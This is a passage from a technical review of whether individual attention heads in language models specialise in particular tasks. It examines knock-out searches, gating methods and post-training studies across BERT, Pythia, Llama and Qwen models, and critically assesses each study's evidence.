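Here n is the number of text samples, and β sets how strongly the procedure favours nearby weights with a low loss. If many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the coefficient is low, and it takes little information to specify weights that work. The "refined" version changes the weights of only one head, and can also restrict the loss to one kind of text.

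The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the types they had identified separately from behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. Heads that used simple algorithms, such as induction, had low values, while heads that had memorised many common word sequences had high ones.

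By the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would handle patterns common in code, and removing it did cause the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. So two heads that perform the same operation can divide it between them by type of text. This is a kind of specialisation, but "the code head" would be a poor name because the head copies repeated patterns in other text too.

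Some heads also changed roles, which a knock-out at a single checkpoint would not have shown. At step 8,500, one head in the lower layer helped predict a set of common word sequences that had little to do with brackets. By the end of training, removing it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, which was also the speciality of a head in the upper layer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the lower head had begun to supply the upper one with information. They tested this on sentences with nested brackets by removing the output of the lower layer's sequence-memorising heads only from the input of the upper head. This removal increased the loss starting at the point in training when they expected the two layers to have begun working together.

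Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their estimates assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the values. The results are convincing because they agree with knock-outs, though the main analysis covers only one very small model.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) looked for similar divergence in Pythia-1.4B by comparing each head's weights with a theoretical prediction. The heads in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24, the other two layers examined. However, heads with different weights do not necessarily perform different tasks.

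### Telling one lamb from another

Rivière and Trott (2025) link heads to a task more directly in *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They used 504 pairs of such sentences, for which people had rated how closely the word's two meanings are related. They compared these ratings with the distance between a model's vectors for the word in the two sentences. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the ratings that these distances explain.

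In the Pythia models, the score rose sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had almost reached its final score of 0.15 by step 2,000. The 410-million-parameter model kept improving and reached 0.52, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended increasingly to the word that determines the meaning ("marinated" or "friendly") as the score rose.

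The timing could be a coincidence, since the model changes in many other ways around step 1,000, such as forming induction heads. Rivière and Trott therefore repeated the measurement at each checkpoint after disabling the two heads in two ways. Both kept the heads' outputs but changed their query and key matrices. One set the matrices to zero, so that the heads could no longer attend selectively, and the other reset them to their values at step 1. As a control, they did the same to two other heads in the same layer.

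The effects of the two interventions began to differ clearly at about 1,000 steps. In the small model, zeroing the target heads' matrices reduced the score by 21 percentage points more, relative to the intact model's score, than zeroing the control heads' matrices. When the step-1 values were restored instead, the difference was 33 points. In the 410M model, Rivière and Trott tested the six heads that had attended most consistently to the deciding word. The average effect on R² across layers was only about 0.001, and the layer with the best score showed no effect. They suggest that this is due to redundancy, because the larger model has 16 times as many heads.

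The small model's heads also handled only part of the task. When Rivière and Trott used the phrase "friendly sort of lamb", only one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", and the other mostly attended to the word just before "lamb". When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", largely different heads attended to it. The 410M model had heads that attended to the deciding word in all these cases. These looked most like general disambiguation heads, but disabling them made hardly any difference. The small model's heads mattered more, but they did something closer to attending to the adjective before a noun.

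In the small model, disabling one of the two heads did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". When they repeated the developmental analysis on versions of the small model with other random starting weights, the pattern of specialisation across heads differed. This would be expected from Chen and colleagues' proof, but also from many other theories. Disabling heads at successive checkpoints shows when a model starts to depend on a head, but researchers would have to intervene in training to find out what made the head develop that way.

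### New heads or old ones after post-training?

After pre-training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on worked answers. This is called distillation if a stronger model wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The frozen-BERT comparison suggested that fine-tuning can account for most of the separation between tasks in a small model. For models that reason step by step, the question is whether post-training creates specialised heads or changes how much existing ones contribute.

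Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that new heads emerge during post-training. They use gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affects the model's output, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the model's "circuit" for a task. They call a head emergent if it is in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the original model's. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on worked solutions, many heads joined the circuit. About half joined within 100 training steps, and most stayed. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, fewer heads joined, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated.

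The contrast held only partly in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In this model, GRPO also brought in many heads across the early and middle layers after step 500, a pattern that Park and colleagues liken to that of supervised fine-tuning.

To test whether emergent heads matter, they set between five and ten of them to zero in two models that had learnt to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they removed heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition; AMC, an easier one; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

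| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original circuit only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original circuit only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
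| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

These results are weak evidence for reasoning heads. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the 1.5B model, removing heads from the original circuit hurt GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent heads did, and removing the trivia heads destroyed performance. In the 7B model, all three removals raised the AIME 2024 score by at least 10 points. Park and colleagues take this to mean that some heads that emerge in post-training interfere with the model's reasoning, but that would not explain why removing the other two sets helped as much or nearly as much. The table also lacks a control in which random heads are removed.

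Removing about ten of the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect, often bringing scores close to zero. However, removing the trivia heads had the same effect in the distilled 1.5B model, so such a drop may only mean that the model can no longer produce coherent answers.

The definition of "emergent" is also loose, because a head just below the cut-off in the original model can join the circuit after a slight change. Park and colleagues also built the two circuits from different text. They used openings such as "To determine the molecular ..." for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem ..." for the reasoning model. Some emergent heads may therefore track the style of the answer.

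One of their own experiments suggests that the heads already affected the model's answers before reinforcement learning. They took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their outputs in the original model. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 56% to 63%. The fall on AIME is only three problems, but halving the outputs could not have changed either score if the heads had done nothing until post-training. Multiplying the same outputs by 1.3 also raised the MATH score, to 60%, so mathematical ability does not simply rise or fall with the heads' output.

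*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning concentrates a new task in a small group of heads that are both necessary and sufficient for it, whereas reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to many heads, none of which becomes indispensable. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but they count the heads that enter a circuit, and many can enter while only a few become critical. Both papers found that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. In the 2026 paper, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the fine-tuned model at peak performance on the new task.

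That agrees with *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning in practice changes only a small part of a model's parameters, even when all of them are trainable. The changed parameters could still be spread over every head. But *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that training only a small, well-chosen subset of heads often worked as well as training much more of the model, so adjusting a few existing heads can be enough.

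Park and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, which can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, and found no heads that were active only when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the circuit contained more heads. Removing some of these extra heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. The intact model did better than the one with heads removed when given many attempts at each AIME problem.

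In some models, the prompt turns reasoning off by including an empty block where the reasoning would go. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) traced a change that reinforcement learning had made in such models to the heads that attend to this block. Attention to the block was concentrated in a small share of the heads, which the paper identified in the model before reinforcement learning. In this case, training changed the model's behaviour through heads that already attended to the block.

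## Knocking out heads in general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models have many more heads than BERT-base, so testing them one at a time takes a lot of compute. Bair and colleagues developed a search that takes less, and used it to look for heads for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models released in 2024, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and roughly 500 to 1,900 heads each.

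### Searching one head at a time

The obvious method is a greedy search. The experimenter sets each head to zero in turn, tests the model on the task, and permanently removes the head whose absence hurts performance the most. The experimenter then repeats this on the damaged model to find the second head, and so on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in total, so finding five heads takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. At 100 questions per evaluation, the model must answer about half a million questions.

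One-shot greedy search stops after the first round and takes the five heads with the largest individual effects. This needs only 1,024 evaluations, but it cannot find a head that matters only after another has been knocked out.

### Removing random groups of heads

Bair and colleagues borrow a technique from signal processing called compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. Here the signal is the list of effects that the heads have on a task. The search has four steps:

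1. Draw M random groups of heads, called masks.
2. For each mask i, set its heads to zero and record the model's accuracy yᵢ on about 100 questions.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the accuracy from the list of missing heads.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, remove them together and test the model on the full benchmarks.

For the third step, let Φᵢⱼ be 1 if mask i removes head j and 0 otherwise. Let xⱼ be the change in accuracy from removing head j, and β₀ the accuracy with nothing removed. A method called the Lasso chooses β₀ and the xⱼ to minimise

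(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the linear model fits the recorded accuracies. The second penalises the size of the effects, with a strength λ of 0.01. Without this penalty, infinitely many solutions would fit, because there are 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements. The penalty favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task, and additivity, meaning that removing several heads does about as much harm as the sum of their individual effects. It therefore treats any interaction between heads as noise. If both assumptions hold, the number of measurements needed should, in theory, grow in proportion to k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N the total. For five heads among 1,024, this expression is about 27, though the number of measurements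 also depends on a constant factor that the theory does not specify. Testing each head separately would take 1,024 measurements.

Take a model with six heads, of which only head 4 matters. The intact model scores 80%, and removing head 4 costs 40 points.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 80% |
| 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 2, 4, 6 | 40% |
| 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

Head 4 is the only head missing in both bad runs and present in all the others, so four masks replace six single-head tests. Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. For example, removing head 1 and removing head 6 might each lower the score by 40 points, while removing head 3 raises it by 40. But those effects add up to 120 points in absolute value, compared with 40 for head 4 alone, so the penalty selects head 4.

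The same masks would miss two heads that back each other up. Suppose instead that heads 1 and 6 can both do the same job, and the model fails only when both are removed. No mask removes both, so every run scores 80% and neither head appears important.

Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B mostly finds heads that matter on their own, because it rarely tests heads in combination. It used 100 masks, each removing 2% of the heads, or about 20. Each head was therefore removed about twice, and any particular pair had only about a 4% chance of ever being removed together.

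With so few measurements per head, it also helps to spread them evenly. If every head had an independent 2% chance of removal, about 13% of the heads would not be removed in any of the 100 masks, and the regression could not score them. Bair and colleagues therefore balance the masks so that each head is removed about equally often. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, removing the five heads found with 100 balanced masks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 48.4 points. The drop was 39.5 points for heads found with 200 unbalanced masks, 47.9 for those found by one-shot greedy search and 55.4 for those found by the full greedy search.

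The search therefore needs about a fiftieth as many evaluations as a full greedy search, not counting those used for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of masks and three mask sizes, and keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when knocked out. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot greedy search needs. Someone who can reuse settings that worked before avoids this tuning and keeps the full saving.

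### What a model loses with five heads

The table gives the average number of points each model lost without the five heads found for a capability, followed by the intact model's score. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words the model produces, as a percentage of the number the intact model produces.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
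|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 of 32.9 | 6.9 of 32.2 | 73.0 of 100 | 32.7 of 41.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 of 65.7 | 10.4 of 46.2 | 36.0 of 100 | 20.1 of 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 of 78.5 | 11.7 of 58.4 | 80.0 of 100 | 18.3 of 65.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 of 63.5 | 49.0 of 53.6 | 21.8 of 100 | 17.4 of 29.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 of 82.6 | 34.9 of 37.6 | 61.2 of 100 | 27.7 of 38.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 of 45.8 | 36.0 of 36.0 | 32.6 of 100 | 30.1 of 56.6 |

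To test whether removing heads for one capability also reduced general performance, Bair and colleagues averaged scores on four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), BoolQ, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Without its mathematics heads, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.0 point on this average. Across all models and capabilities, the loss ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points.

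Two controls also support the mathematics result in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, which gives a necessity of 0.44 by Li and Subramani's formula. Replacing the outputs of the five mathematics heads with their averages instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so using zeros explains little of the drop. The random-head control covers only this model.

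The evidence for the other capabilities is less clear. Knocking out the code heads of Qwen-2.5-7B caused the largest average loss on the general benchmarks, 3.7 points, but the model's HellaSwag score fell by 9 points. Knocking out its rhyming heads lowered that score by 10 points. Without its code heads, Qwen-2.5-14B solved no programming problems. It may have lost the ability to program, or it may only have stopped writing its answers in a usable form.

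The swearing test consists of 12 prompts, such as a request for a list of words to filter from a website, and Bair and colleagues used half of them to find the heads. A model that refuses, or that replaces letters with asterisks, would score as badly as one that has lost its knowledge of the words. The heads might therefore control whether the model refuses or censors swear words, rather than its knowledge of them. The results also vary widely between runs. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the standard deviation was 30.2 points, nearly as large as the average loss.

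The detailed results compare each capability only with the four general benchmarks. They don't show, for example, how well the models write code without their mathematics heads. Calculating a dissociation score for these models would require testing every task against every other task's heads, as Li, Wang and colleagues did in BERT.

### Heads that fetch the numbers

The transfer from word problems to plain arithmetic was strong in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered its score on an arithmetic dataset by 60.2 points, while removing the heads found with arithmetic lowered its GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Removing the code heads found with MBPP lowered its score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by about 16 points.

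Such transfer does not always occur in the smaller models. Knocking out the GSM8K heads lowers the arithmetic score by 53.6 points in Llama-3.2-3B but by only 2.0 in Llama-3.2-1B. The two lists have two heads in common for the 3B model and none for the 1B model. Transfer from MBPP to HumanEval is also weak, at 4.0 points in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 1B model.

Two of the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, L16H21 (layer 16, head 21, both counted from zero) and L15H13, matter far more than the rest. Removing just these two lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 35 points. According to Bair and colleagues, an earlier study of arithmetic had already identified both heads and found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second.

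In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", taking the replacement outputs from prompts with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". Very few heads had much effect. Each copied information from one position, either a number or the operator, to the final position. Feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, the release before Llama-3.1-8B, so the agreement with the Llama-3.1-8B results suggests that the two releases share these heads.

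Two unrelated methods thus identified the same heads, and patching shows that these heads move the numbers to the place where other components calculate. Word problems also require this step, which would explain why the heads matter on both datasets. Their role also helps explain why they are necessary but not sufficient, since other parts of the model still have to interpret the question and calculate the answer. A task can have few necessary heads even if many different sets of heads would suffice for it. Bair and colleagues did not test whether these two heads also move numbers for other purposes, such as comparing dates.

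In some models, the unit that specialises in a task may be a group of heads rather than a single head. All six models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but have separate queries. Three of the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B are adjacent heads in the same group. Bair and colleagues suggest that heads in a group may read the same stored information in parallel.

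### Unstable lists and interacting heads

To test how well the search recovers the most important heads, Bair and colleagues compared its results with those of one-shot greedy search on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 evaluations, the search found on average a third of the five heads that greedy search ranked highest. With 300, it found just over half. Even of the top two heads, it found only half with 100 evaluations and 67% with 300.

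They attribute this to only two heads mattering much for GSM8K, which leaves the other places on the list to heads with small effects that are hard to rank. The published lists for the 8B model support this. Full greedy search, one-shot search and both forms of compressed sensing all include L16H21 and L15H13 for GSM8K. For each of the other three capabilities, the four methods agree on exactly one head. The rest of a list may include heads selected by chance. If a head happens to be missing from the same masks as L15H13, the regression can attribute part of the damage to that head.

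A related question is whether a linear model is good enough at all. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, allow for interactions. Their model of the accuracy has the form

accuracy = β₀ + Σ xⱼ + Σ xⱼₖ + …

where the first sum runs over the missing heads, the second over pairs of missing heads, and further terms over larger groups. In the earlier example of two backup heads, both individual effects would be zero and the pair's effect large and negative. Even 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, so estimating every term separately is impractical. Butler and colleagues first fit a set of decision trees to the recorded accuracies. A tree can branch on whether one head is missing and then on whether a second is, so it picks up combinations naturally. They then extract the largest terms from the trees.

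They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 231 questions on American history, using 120 for the search and the rest for testing. They took the heads of three layers at a time and recorded the accuracy for 5,000 random subsets, aiming to keep the best heads and prune the rest. In early, middle and late layers, choosing heads using interactions gave more accurate pruned models than choosing them with the Lasso. Interactions also explained more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Since the outputs of heads within a layer are just added together, these same-layer interactions must arise in later computation.

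This doesn't refute the linear method, because the two experiments damage the model to different degrees. Butler and colleagues' random subsets leave out about half of the 96 heads, while Bair and colleagues remove about 2% of all heads at a time. The effects of removing heads can be roughly additive when few are removed, but interact strongly once much of a layer is gone. Finding a few indispensable heads also requires less precision than finding the best set to keep, which other researchers look for by fitting a gate for every head.

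Bair and colleagues also compared the two methods on GSM8K. Knocking out the heads that ProxySPEX found in 500 evaluations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 41.9 points, and knocking out those that their own method found in 300 lowered it by 41.1. The conditions were unequal, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget but searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two main mathematics heads, while their own method searched the whole model.

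### Heads that many tasks need

The search sometimes returns universal heads, which Bair and colleagues remove from the lists before testing specificity. They found these heads in all three Llama models and the two larger Qwen models, always in the first two layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head, L1H29, lowered GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2%, MBPP and HumanEval to zero, and MMLU from 68.0% to 23.2%, which is about the level of guessing. On word problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP, it answered every request with the same function for testing whether a number is prime, and on HumanEval it produced only repeated punctuation.

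"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, because knocking out L1H29 hardly changed swearing and rhyming. Those tests need only short answers, so the head may matter most for keeping long answers coherent. That cannot be its only role, though, because knocking it out also affected multiple-choice tests. Knocking out L1H31, another universal head, hurt GSM8K performance almost as much but lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

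Researchers know little about how these heads work. Bair and colleagues found that a third head, L0H31, puts nearly all of its attention on the marker that opens the text. They suggest that it may help set up attention sinks, which are positions at the start of a text where many heads put attention they don't need elsewhere. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head.

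Filtering out universal heads makes the remaining ones look more specific. This is legitimate when the goal is to find task-specific heads, but the small losses on general benchmarks then partly reflect the selection. The filtering also helps reconcile these results with those for BERT, where most of the damage from pruning was common to several tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the heads at a time and kept the shared ones on their lists, whereas a list of five heads can leave them out.

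### Heads for a type of question

Bair and colleagues also applied the search to WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads found for each subject lowered the score on that subject by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points respectively. None of the other search methods produced a large drop either.

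In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head was enough to lower WMDP scores. Without L0H14, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 64.5% to 23.4% on biology, from 45.1% to 24.8% on chemistry and from 40.7% to 25.6% on cybersecurity, all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But its score on MMLU, which covers many harmless subjects, also fell, from 60.4% to 23.7%. GSM8K, arithmetic and programming scores barely changed. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, L0H22, which ranks first for all three WMDP subjects.

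Bair and colleagues conclude that these heads handle the format of the questions. Removing L0H14 probably only took away the model's ability to answer in that format, although someone who looked only at the WMDP biology score would think it had deleted dangerous knowledge.

Bair and colleagues describe the format as "knowledge-based multiple choice", but ARC-Challenge also consists of multiple-choice science questions, and its score rose by 0.4 points without L0H14. The scoring may explain the difference. Testers commonly score MMLU and WMDP by the letter the model prefers, and ARC-Challenge by the probability it gives to each answer's text. The head may therefore help match letters to options. They did not test this.

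### Do larger models localise more?

Bair and colleagues think that scale matters, partly because the 8B model has no such format heads. They suggest that heads for specific subjects may appear only in larger models. The losses of 0.5 to 3.2 points in the 8B model support this only weakly, since they show little localisation of any kind.

They also claim more generally that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, because removing five heads damages them more. Their GSM8K results don't support this. Qwen-2.5 lost 31.7 points at 3B parameters, 60.5 at 7B and only 23.3 at 14B. Llama lost 22.8 points at 1B, 40.8 at 3B and 40.6 in the largest model.

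One problem with comparing losses in points is that a model can't lose more than its intact score. The 1B Llama model started at 32.9%, so it could not have lost 40 points. As a share of the intact score, the Llama losses fall with size, from 69% to 62% to 52%. The Qwen losses are 50%, 73% and 51%. The 14B model's intact score of 45.8% is suspiciously low, since the 3B model scored 63.5%. If the test failed to recognise many of the 14B model's correct answers, neither measure is reliable for that model. The other capabilities don't support the claim either, since none shows losses that rise steadily with size in both families, in points or as a share.

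Removing five heads halved the score in both the 3B Qwen model and the 14B model. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in the 3B model but 0.26% of those in the 14B model, so the larger model depended on a smaller share of its heads. A fair test would need a definition of localisation, chosen in advance, as either a small number of heads or a small share of them. It would also need models that all do well on the task before any heads are removed.

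### Heads sorted by kind of reasoning

Benchmarks such as GSM8K require several operations at once. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these operations by using GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, such as retrieving a fact from the question, recalling knowledge, calculating or drawing an inference. Human annotators checked the steps and labels. In a problem about a discounted newspaper subscription, for example, finding the normal price in the text is retrieval, and working out the discount is calculation.

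They then chose heads without knocking any out. They recorded the outputs of all heads while a model answered the small questions, and trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs. The heads that most influenced the classifier's prediction of a function became that function's "cognitive heads". Each function's list contains between 5% and 20% of a model's heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 59 for calculation and 142 for logical reasoning.

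A classifier can use any signal that accompanies a function, even one the model does not need. Ma and colleagues therefore tested each list by multiplying its heads' outputs by a small factor, such as 0.001, which almost silences them. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random heads. They counted an answer as unaffected if it remained close enough to the model's original answer in wording or meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing random heads left 85% of retrieval answers unaffected, while silencing retrieval heads left only 8% unaffected. The gap was smaller for calculation, at 83% for random heads and 66% for calculation heads.

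The pattern held for most functions in the six Llama, Qwen and Yi models. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, silencing the calculation heads harmed calculation less than silencing random heads did, leaving 80% of answers unaffected compared with 70%. The study reports no error bars, so it is unclear how many of the smaller gaps are meaningful.

Comparing two functions gives a better test of specificity:

| Model | Silenced heads | Retrieval answers unaffected | Recall answers unaffected |
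|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Qwen3-8B shows a clear double dissociation, since recall and retrieval each declined much more when their own heads were silenced than when the other's were. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, silencing the retrieval heads harmed recall slightly more than silencing the recall heads did. Another measure of answer similarity shows the recall heads having the larger effect, so the result depends on how one counts a changed answer.

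Ma and colleagues also silenced the calculation heads on 100 GSM8K problems. Silencing 59 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy by 44 points, from 82% to 38%. Bair and colleagues got a similar drop by removing only five heads from the same model. The test questions and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the 59 heads show signs of calculation without being needed for it. Searching by knock-out finds fewer heads because it tests directly whether heads are needed.

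### English heads and Hindi heads

Heads may also specialise by language, which can be confused with specialisation by task. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) kept the task constant and varied the language. He gave a compressed version of Cohere's multilingual model Aya-23-8B 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi. He removed one head at a time from roughly the last 12 of the model's 32 layers, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were correct.

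Naufil sorted the heads by whether they affect only English, only Hindi, both or neither. Of the 384 heads, he classed 31 as affecting only English and only 12 as affecting neither. It is implausible that nearly every head in these layers matters to at least one language. With 500 questions, a single changed verdict moves the score by 0.2 points, and he counts heads that raise the score as well as those that lower it. He reports no minimum effect, significance test or control for inconsistency in the judge, so many heads may have been assigned to a language by chance.

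In contrast, earlier work by Kim and colleagues, which Naufil cites, found that the most important heads in translation models were much the same for different language pairs. Naufil aims to make a model smaller by removing the heads for languages that its users don't need. That would require removing a whole list of Hindi heads at once and checking that the model still works in English, but he removed only one head at a time.

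## Learning which heads to keep for a task

The compressed-sensing search of Bair and colleagues finds heads whose removal harms performance, so it can miss a head that has a backup. An experimenter can also learn which heads to keep. Each head gets a gate, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to maximise the model's performance on the task. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while fitting its gates, but newer methods freeze the weights and train only the gates.

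### One gate per head, fitted three times

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits a gate between 0 and 1 for each attention head to make the correct text as probable as possible. The method needs only prompts and correct answers, which can be worked solutions with many steps. Activation patching needs matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to write for competition mathematics because one problem may involve an infinite series of cosines and the next an equation with complex solutions. Fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, because there is only one number to fit per head.

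A single fit would be ambiguous. If a head has no effect on the task, moving its gate does not change the loss, and the gate stays roughly where it started. An open gate could then mean that the task needs the head, or only that training had no reason to close it. Nam and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes on every gate:

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(Gₗₕ)

The first sum runs over the examples, each with a prompt x and a correct text y, and the second runs over all heads h in all layers l. The function σ⁻¹(g) = log(g / (1 − g)) is large and positive for an open gate and large and negative for a closed one. Training minimises L, so a positive λ favours open gates and a negative λ favours closed ones. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep the prediction term dominant.

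They first fit the gates with λ = 0. They then fit them twice more from that result, once with a positive λ to obtain G⁺ and once with a negative λ to obtain G⁻. Since both fits start from the same gate values, any difference between G⁺ and G⁻ should come from λ alone.

Gates that matter to the task resist the pressure. The table shows three imaginary heads on an arithmetic task, with invented values.

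| What the head does | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a number from the current question | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Copies a number from an earlier, unrelated question | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Tracks rhyme | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The head that copies the right number is facilitating. Its gate stays open even under pressure to close, because closing it would make the correct answer less likely. The head that copies the wrong number is interfering, and its gate stays closed even under pressure to open. The rhyme head is irrelevant, so its gate opens or closes with the pressure.

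The formula for irrelevance in the last column comes from the paper's table of roles. The paper's text gives G⁻ × (1 − G⁺) instead, and the October 2025 version still contains both. The formula in the text must be a slip, because for the rhyme head it gives 0.03 × 0.02, which is practically zero. The three scores in the table add up to 1 plus that product, so their total is about 1 unless a gate stays open under pressure to close and closes under pressure to open. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits occasionally conflict.

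To check the roles, they ranked the heads by each score and worked down each list, switching gates fully on or off while the other gates stayed as in G⁺. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. Switching off interfering heads made the correct text more likely until none were left. These results support the roles, but they had fitted the gates to raise the probability of the correct text, so the check mainly confirms that the sorting works as intended.

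### More heads for mathematics

Nam and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, and two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) and one without. They used worked solutions to mathematics problems, questions about syntax, and questions that require common sense. For each model and task, they repeated the fitting with ten random seeds.

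A head counted as having a role if its score for that role was at least 0.5. On average, 52.6% of heads were facilitating for mathematics, compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for common sense. Irrelevant heads made up 39.0%, 63.0% and 64.6% respectively. The four models had very similar distributions of scores, with an average correlation of 0.99. The models have different numbers of heads, so this similarity does not mean that corresponding heads had the same roles.

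Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics uses more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. The form of the answers may also contribute. A worked solution requires the model to write English and mathematical notation as well as calculate, so a head that helps with any of these can count as facilitating for "mathematics". The log-probability of a text is also summed over all its tokens, so unless the experimenter adjusts for length, a long solution has more weight than a short answer relative to the same pressure on the gates. Fitting the gates to the final answers alone would show how much of the difference remains.

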